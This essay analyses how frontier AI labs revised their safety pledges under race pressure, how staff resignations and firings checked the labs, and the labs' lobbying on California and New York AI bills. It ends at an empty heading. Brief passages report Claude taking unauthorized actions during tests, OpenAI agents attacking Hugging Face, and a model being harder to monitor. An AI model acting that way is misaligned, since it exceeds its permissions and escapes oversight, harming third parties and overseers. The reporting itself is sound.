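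Later models differ on whether fear of a disaster would slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if the winner gains a big enough advantage, competitors race as though the risk did not exist, no matter how large the catastrophe. This is roughly because everyone suffers the disaster whoever causes it, so a competitor that holds back gives up the advantage without escaping the danger. But in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

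None of these models measures how large a real lab's enmity is or how much speed it gives up for safety. But the 2013 model suggests that labs in a close race would avoid promises that bind them whatever their rivals do, and would prefer promises that depend on the size of their lead or on other labs' behavior.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

A team with low enmity toward its rivals would willingly help a careful one to win. OpenAI promised to do this in its 2018 charter, committing to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Five years later, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise and the cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with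 a good outcome.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omitted the promise (Euronews, 2026). According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the new text implies that OpenAI will prioritize staying competitive if it has to. OpenAI noted that it had become a much larger force in the world. Altman wrote on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

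If it is dangerous for anyone to win alone, helping one project win would be a mistake, but this reasoning would let OpenAI keep competing in every case where its 2018 promise was supposed to make it stop. The promise was also easy to avoid, because OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI and shared its values. The attorneys general had made OpenAI's business adopt the charter only six months earlier, so it is unclear whether the promise still has any force.

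### Exceptions for what rivals do

In the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. It made no allowance for other labs' conduct until April 2025, when it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise risk worldwide and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It promised that before adjusting its requirements it would confirm that the risk had changed, and that it would announce any adjustment publicly and ensure the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

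Google's change concerned what customers could do with its AI. Its 2018 principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". In February 2025 it deleted the list and instead promised oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis, who had negotiated in 2014 for an ethics board to limit Google's control of AGI, announced the change with James Manyika, another Google executive. They cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it.

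In both cases the companies blamed competition, which is also a convenient excuse. A company that wants revenue from military contracts or earlier releases will find it less embarrassing to talk about careless rivals or authoritarian governments. The stated reasons are therefore better evidence of how the companies wanted to justify the changes than of why they made them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

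Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was much stricter at first. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, and set required safeguards for each level. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases if its models' capabilities advanced faster than it could put those safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

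In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not treat a danger in its own models as acceptable because other companies' models posed the same danger. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the 2023 policy's most notable feature.

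Anthropic retreated from this position in two steps. In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it wrote that if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would also have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

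The second step came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

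Rivals were only part of the explanation, because Anthropic also described problems that a lab with no competitors would have had. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before the results were. Anthropic also thought that no company could meet some of the highest requirements alone. The research organization RAND had judged that the strongest level of protection against theft of a model was "currently not possible".

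Anthropic weakened its safety promise because of what rivals might do, though it conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The race model predicts this, because in it the leader cuts its precautions to avoid being overtaken, and is then never overtaken.

What remains of the promise to delay depends on Anthropic's position in the race:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead** with a model that could dramatically speed up research, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
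- **If all its leading competitors have strong safety measures**, it will match them, and will delay until it can.
- **If one competitor adopts a better safeguard** at a reasonable cost, it will try hard to match it but won't necessarily delay.

The first of these is roughly the formula D/e in words. The list has no commitment to delay in a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic's founders gave such a race as a reason for having a careful lab at the frontier.

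*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, defends the revision and says the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. This is accurate from October 2024 onward, but it overstates the 2023 text, which had only the emergency exception and rejected comparisons with rivals' models. People who joined Anthropic because of the original policy had good reason to think it was firmer than the post suggests.

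The new version is stronger in other ways. Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to have outsiders review it in certain cases. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relied heavily on the argument that rivals were just as dangerous, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report. This gave the trustees more say than they have under the company's charter. But the board can change the policy without the trustees' approval, as long as it consults them, and Anthropic had revised it four more times by July 2026.

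### Delays in 2026

Even with weaker promises, labs delayed some work in 2026. In August, OpenAI adopted extra safety practices because it had found that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities got ahead of safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a role reversal, because Anthropic had just said that it would not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report.

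Anthropic soon paused some training as well, after Claude took unauthorized actions during tests. In one case, an outside evaluator's test environment mistakenly allowed internet access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) said that both labs were slowing some of their work "but neither is stopping".

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

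Roberto Tallarita had expected investors to punish a decision like Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares jumped. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought that six weeks would make little difference to Anthropic's revenue. Still, the jump counts against the view that a listed lab cannot delay a release without an immediate loss.

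The delay also complicates Anthropic's argument about pausing. Earlier in 2026 the company had said that a pause by one lab would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Yet it then put off training without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic thought it was more than six weeks ahead. Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, which implies that it had a lead to give up. Delaying would be harder if it let a less careful rival get in front, and Anthropic has not had to make that choice in public.

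### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic took its most expensive stand over how a customer could use its models. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, relaxing its usual terms for national security work but still prohibiting "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, the day Anthropic's weaker scaling policy took effect, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until February 27 to accept that term. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion.

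Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement reflected similar limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But OpenAI agreed that the department could use its models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic's version would have prohibited certain uses even if they were legal. If a contract relies mainly on existing law, the government can loosen the limits by changing the law or its own policies.

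On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also stop defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use posed a national security risk covered by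 a 2018 law on government purchasing. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

The contract was worth only a little over 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But the company was earning much less in February, and it could not know how many contractors and other customers it might lose. It refused even though one of the most powerful customers in the world had explicitly threatened it and a direct competitor was ready to take its place. That refusal is much better evidence of commitment than anything in a policy document.

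But the refusal did not slow Anthropic's research. The race model is about precautions that make a team lose its lead, whereas Anthropic gave up money and political goodwill. A lab might accept that loss and still be unwilling to fall behind. Anthropic may also have gained from the dispute, since a public stand on principle can attract employees and customers.

OpenAI's deal also reduced what Anthropic's refusal could achieve. The Pentagon still got a frontier model for classified work, so the refusal mainly affected who supplied it. If the limits Altman described hold up in practice, Anthropic may have helped OpenAI get them by drawing attention to the issue. Outsiders can't tell, because the same publicity would have made it awkward for any supplier to accept a contract without limits.

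### Whether careful labs raise their rivals' standards

Amodei says that in Anthropic's "race to the top", the company's safety methods spread once it publishes them, and its good practices attract talented people, which pushes other companies to copy those practices. When candidates chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He writes that those companies "almost without fail" became more interested in the practice after a few candidates had done so.

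This is plausible, because labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But the claim comes from the head of a company that benefits from it, and the strategy works best for practices that candidates can see and care about. Amodei also admits to a "real tension" in the strategy. A leading lab can do more to raise other labs' standards, but taking the lead speeds up the whole field.

Anthropic's main example is the safety framework itself. Anthropic said that within a few months of its 2023 policy, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. The order of events also fits another explanation, that all three labs were responding to the same governments:

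- **July 2023:** leading AI companies, including all three labs, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **November 2023:** Britain held a summit on AI safety, before which it asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies.
- **December 2023:** OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework.
- **May 2024:** Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, a few days before a summit in Seoul where 16 companies promised to produce such documents.

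DeepMind took eight months, and its timing fits the Seoul summit better than Anthropic's example. OpenAI's timing fits both explanations. Anthropic credited the basic design to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and said it had also drawn on government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Outside researchers and officials were therefore already discussing the idea of tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic probably made the idea easier to adopt by showing that a company could put it into practice, but the other labs might well have written similar documents without its example.

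Labs may also weaken one another's safety commitments. Anthropic's footnote on lowering safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model came six months before OpenAI's similar clause. If the order of publication is evidence that Anthropic raised OpenAI's standards in 2023, it is equally good evidence that Anthropic lowered them in 2025. A change in the political climate could also explain both revisions, just as government pressure could explain both 2023 frameworks.

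The evidence is better for particular safety methods. To meet its 2023 policy, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025 and judged the burden reasonable. Anthropic says some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. When one lab does this work first, the precaution becomes easier for other labs to adopt. In the race model, a team would then lose less speed for each increase in safety (s), which would reduce the risk even if the teams' enmity stayed the same.

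The frameworks have also influenced legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organization outside the company, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Some of these rules require companies to publish a framework, so a careful lab can raise its rivals' standards by giving legislators something to copy, even when market pressure would not have been enough. But the rules mainly require companies to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. Labs still have a good deal of freedom to decide what to do when a rival is about to overtake them, and they have weakened their promises about that situation.

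## Employees as a check on the company's purpose

A lab's founding purpose attracts people who care about it. When the lab weakens a promise, the employees who joined because of that promise are often the first to object. Few people can train or study frontier models well, so managers may have to give way when these employees threaten to resign or to criticize the lab in public.

Whether managers back down from a decision depends partly on how many employees object to it. Suppose a lab expects to earn an extra $500 million by skipping two months of safety tests, and each senior researcher who resigns costs it $30 million in delays and recruitment. If 20 researchers would resign, the lab would lose $600 million, so it does better to run the tests. If only 10 would resign, a lab that cared only about money would skip the tests.

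In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, which forced the directors to take Altman back. But they used that power against a board whose job was to protect the mission. Employees are a check on managers only if they care more about the company's purpose than about their boss, their projects and their shares.

Employees can also become a weaker check over time. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organization's decline are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its most active critics. If 30 of a lab's 100 safety researchers would oppose a reckless release, and 15 of those 30 resign over an earlier dispute, the share of opponents falls from 30% to about 18%. It may fall further when the lab replaces them, because the new recruits will have heard about the dispute and taken the job anyway.

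### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

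Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised 20%. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups, and Leike went to Anthropic. This immediately left OpenAI with fewer people pressing for this work and a rival with more. Before the end of May, OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. The resignations probably hastened this, though OpenAI did not give them as the reason. Altman left the committee in September, and it later gained the power to stop a release.

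The same month, Vox revealed that former employees had been quiet because OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement. It forbade them ever to criticize the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, although he said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

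Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares back. OpenAI said it had never done so. Within about a week of the first article, it dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. This is the clearest case of a lab changing its conduct because of its staff, but it took a journalist and a few people willing to risk losing a lot of money. It also means that the silence of those who left OpenAI before 2024 was weak evidence of what they thought about the company.

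On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former lab employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that laws protecting whistleblowers mostly cover illegal acts, whereas many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
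- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. The next month Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had included terms against criticizing the company, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. California's SB 53 later gave some lab employees legal protection for reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities or their managers, but not for posting about them online.

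### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

By 2026 many more employees were willing to speak under their own names. That July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan.

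Signing the statement took little courage, because senior managers signed it too, and it demanded nothing of the signatories' employers. It may still have made later action easier, because employees who might resign together first have to know that their colleagues share their concern. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at another lab, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate.

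Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In his resignation thread, he wrote that AI's developers think it might wipe out humanity before 2030 and are not saying so for publicity. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He said people at Anthropic had, but were racing to be first because they expected any rival to be less responsible.

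Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported him, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

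Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Giving up that money to speak out is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. Mills calls him a whistleblower, but he was making a prediction about Anthropic and did not report any misconduct there.

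In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views of the thread within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation received. He also quoted Dario Amodei as saying he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

Days after the resignation, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that he wanted to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He might well have done the same without Coxon, but the resignation and his senior staff's support for it made doing nothing harder. According to Amodei, the evaluators had started work by November.

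Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He had planned to explain his decision later, but Coxon's thread prompted him to do it at once. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's partly through luck.

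### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the attack independently.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said in a public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

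The researchers gave their side in social media posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni):

- **Korbak** said that a manager told him verbally that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said senior managers knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
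- **Wang** said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and, she said, failed to remove it when she asked. She clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three fired OpenAI employees denied being the source of a September news report that the company's Astra model was harder to monitor. OpenAI told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

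Nobody outside the company can tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and three people who have just lost their jobs will describe their own conduct favorably. But the dismissals can discourage other employees whichever account is true, because someone who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can be sure of not repeating it only by telling outside evaluators as little as possible.

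Wang wrote that they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. In April 2024 it had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team for allegedly leaking information. He later said he had checked a document about safety for anything sensitive, then shared it with outside researchers for comment. OpenAI disputed his account of the dismissal.

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, avoid changes that would make models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns.

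The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it did not. On November 16, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI) announced pilot projects with METR and three other organizations, with protocols for the assessors' discussions with employees. But Altman had promised on September 12 to give outsiders "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the program did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different and apparently weaker commitment it had made under a White House accord.

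### Employees' shares at Anthropic

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR. That averages about $44 million each. If the estimate includes the founders' stakes of more than $20 billion each, everyone else averages about $17 million or less. Early employees presumably own far more than recent ones.

Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day. An employee with $44 million in shares who sold the full tenth would still lose about $2 million if a delayed model cut the share price by 5%. Roberto Tallarita therefore thinks founders and staff could unite against Anthropic's trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a model. Employees can vote on one disputed board seat, and many also vote as shareholders.

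Staff who expect a serious chance of human extinction have a strong reason to vote for the delay anyway, since they would die too. A person with $40 million might give up $2 million to reduce that chance by one percentage point. Shares are more likely to affect what employees believe about the risk than how they vote given those beliefs. Someone with a fortune at stake will find it easier to conclude that a model is safe enough, and may sincerely believe it.

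The same wealth can also make employees more independent. Even by the lower average, an employee could have cashed out about $1.7 million on the first day, enough for most people to resign without much financial hardship. The prospect of wealth most strongly discourages resignation among employees whose shares have not vested, because they would forfeit everything they expected to receive. Coxon resigned even though his shares had not vested.

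### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed the methods behind modern AI, called on employees who put safety first to leave the frontier labs (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). He wrote from experience, having minimized his colleagues' warnings for years because he needed to believe his own research was harmless. He argued that the labs' safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the claim that each company has to win because only it would use AI responsibly.

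Bengio acknowledged that staff have real reasons to stay, especially their access to information and resources that the public lacks. He also has an interest in the matter, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and told his readers that it needed "people like you".

Korbak and his colleagues published their letter the same day. Although they had just lost their jobs, they urged their former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission", which is much easier to do from inside the company. Amodei's case for staying is the founders' original argument that careful people should be among those building AI.

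The effect of an employee leaving depends largely on what they do at the lab and who would replace them. Coxon's research made models more capable, so his leaving may slow Anthropic slightly if his replacement is less skilled. If a safety researcher leaves, the replacement may be less skilled or less willing to object, which could make the lab more dangerous.

Bengio's point about shipping complicates this, because safety research can also speed up releases. The classifiers against biological weapons that Anthropic built to meet its 2023 policy reduced a serious risk, but they also removed an obstacle to selling more powerful models. Whether they did more good than harm depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. If it would have delayed releases, the classifiers sped up the race, but if it would have weakened its policy instead, they made its models safer with little delay.

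The number of people who leave matters too. One resignation is unlikely to stop a project, and resignations will probably attract less publicity as they become more common. If most of a lab's safety staff left together, managers would find it hard to claim that they were developing AI carefully, but if the lab carried on, fewer people there would be able to notice a problem. Threatening to leave over a specific decision avoids some of this loss of oversight, provided that managers believe the threat. Employees are unlikely to make such a threat if they have accepted the race as inevitable, as Coxon told TIME many of his colleagues had. He said they were trying to do their own work as safely as they could.

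### Scientists with jobs outside the company

Many leading scientists in early biotechnology could quit a company without giving up their research. Boyer remained a professor at UCSF while Genentech grew, and Gilbert returned to Harvard after leaving Biogen in the mid-1980s. Their reputations depended on other scientists, who could read their papers and repeat their experiments. Competition to recruit such scientists also encouraged Genentech to let its staff publish.

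This independence did not make them guardians of safety. The founders had not promised to put safety first, so staff had no such purpose to enforce. Many university scientists had also opposed the bills of 1977. And a university post did not always make it safe to speak, as Ursula Goodenough found at Harvard.

An AI researcher who wants to work on the most capable models has few possible employers, and nearly all of them compete with one another. Leike could continue his research after leaving OpenAI only by joining a competitor. METR and LawZero offer respected jobs outside the companies, closer to what Boyer had at UCSF. But Boyer's university laboratory could do much of Genentech's early science, whereas METR can study an AI company's unreleased models only as far as the company allows.

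## How AI labs have responded to outside rules

Outside evaluators such as METR need a lab's permission unless a law gives them access, and the labs have had considerable influence over which laws pass. The labs' letters, proposed amendments and donations since 2023 can be checked against two opposing arguments about companies whose founders feared AI.

The hopeful argument is that safety-motivated AI labs should be unusually easy to regulate. In the race model, a careful leader cuts its precautions because a rival might overtake it. A rule that sets the same minimum precautions for everyone removes that reason. Founders who sincerely fear human extinction should want the rule even if it costs them money.

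Pessimists argue that people who started a lab because they thought others would be careless may trust themselves, see an inspector as unnecessary, and prefer rules that copy what their lab already does. These founders may also gain from rules that burden newcomers. A law that cost every lab $20 million a year in paperwork would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Lawfare notes that legislators have tried to prevent this by exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, though start-ups dispute that the exemption spares them the cost.

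Under either argument, a lab would say it supports regulation. The arguments differ on which amendments it would seek and how it would respond to a rule that could prevent a product launch.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take precautions against disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The early version would also have created a state agency to oversee developers and let the attorney general sue a careless lab before any harm occurred.

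Anthropic told Wiener that July that it would support the bill if he amended it. Among other things, it asked him to:

- restrict lawsuits before a disaster to a few cases, such as a lab that had no safety plan, lied about its plan or posed an imminent threat;
- drop the new agency;
- drop a duty on cloud companies to check who was renting very large amounts of computing power;
- narrow the protection for whistleblowers.

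Dario Amodei did much of this work himself. In a December 2026 post, reported in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), he wrote that he had drafted several alternative designs for the bill and most of the letter proposing amendments. He thought the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, because the large companies hated it far more than most legislation.

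Wiener accepted several of the changes, including removing the agency and ruling out most lawsuits before a disaster had occurred. In August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said Anthropic was not certain of this. He also phoned Newsom to repeat the company's position.

OpenAI opposed the bill even after the amendments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill could drive talent out of California and that the federal government should handle dangers to national security. Google and Meta opposed it too. Meta, which released its main models for anyone to download, objected that a developer should not be held responsible for what others did with them. TechNet, a trade group to which Microsoft belongs, also lobbied against it. Unexpectedly, Elon Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI the year before,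 said California should probably pass the bill, though he called it "a tough call". More than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs also urged Newsom to sign it, including some whose employers were lobbying against it. Newsom vetoed it that September.

OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with its founders' early statements. Altman wrote in 2015 that they would "aggressively support all regulation", and in May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. But in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. OpenAI could consistently prefer federal rules to state ones, but the requirement he opposed in 2025 was a federal one, similar to the licensing he had requested.

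Anthropic's conduct partly fits both arguments. Of the large labs, it was the most favorable to the bill, and its support might have helped the bill become law. But its amendments removed most of the state's power to act before a disaster, which was the part of the bill most likely to interfere with a launch. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should hold labs responsible for results and let them find the methods. That approach is reasonable for ordinary accidents but weaker for the extreme dangers that Anthropic's founders feared, because a lawsuit after a catastrophe may come too late and no company could pay for the damage.

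### The transparency laws of California and New York

Senator Scott Wiener tried again in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, which would make the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described the approach as "trust, but verify". Before the bill passed, legislators removed most of the verification by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) found that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. Late amendments also reduced the number of employees protected by its whistleblower section, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

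Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, and no other leading lab did. It said it would have preferred a federal law, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a lab as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or agreed to federal testing. Meta called SB 53 a positive step, but that same year it set up a political fund to support California candidates who favored lighter AI rules.

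The endorsement helped Wiener but required little sacrifice from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and reports on its models. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which Anthropic now earns in about eight minutes. The law mainly forces less open rivals to do what Anthropic was already doing, so a company following either argument would have supported it.

OpenAI's conduct toward the bill's supporters is better evidence of how open it is to outside rules. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered an OpenAI subpoena to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that had campaigned for SB 53. Calvin said it demanded his private messages about the bill. OpenAI replied that it was looking for links to Musk. Encode had supported his lawsuit against the company. This may have been the motive, but messages about a California safety bill had little to do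 with Musk's claims, and a small group can seldom afford to fight such a demand.

New York's RAISE Act of June 2025 originally went further. It would have forbidden a lab to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had no official position but that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, answered that it did not apply to smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating a version much closer to SB 53, which dropped the ban on releases and capped fines at $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it.

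After SB 53 passed, Anthropic pushed for tougher bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, Amodei wrote in the December post. He said the company had also played a key part in passing an Illinois law he considers the strongest in the country. WIRED had reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was backing a different Illinois bill, which would have limited labs' liability for mass deaths and other disasters if they had published safety reports and had not acted recklessly. Anthropic opposed that bill. The two labs were seeking nearly opposite laws from the same legislature, although their founders had started with similar fears.

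### The European code of practice

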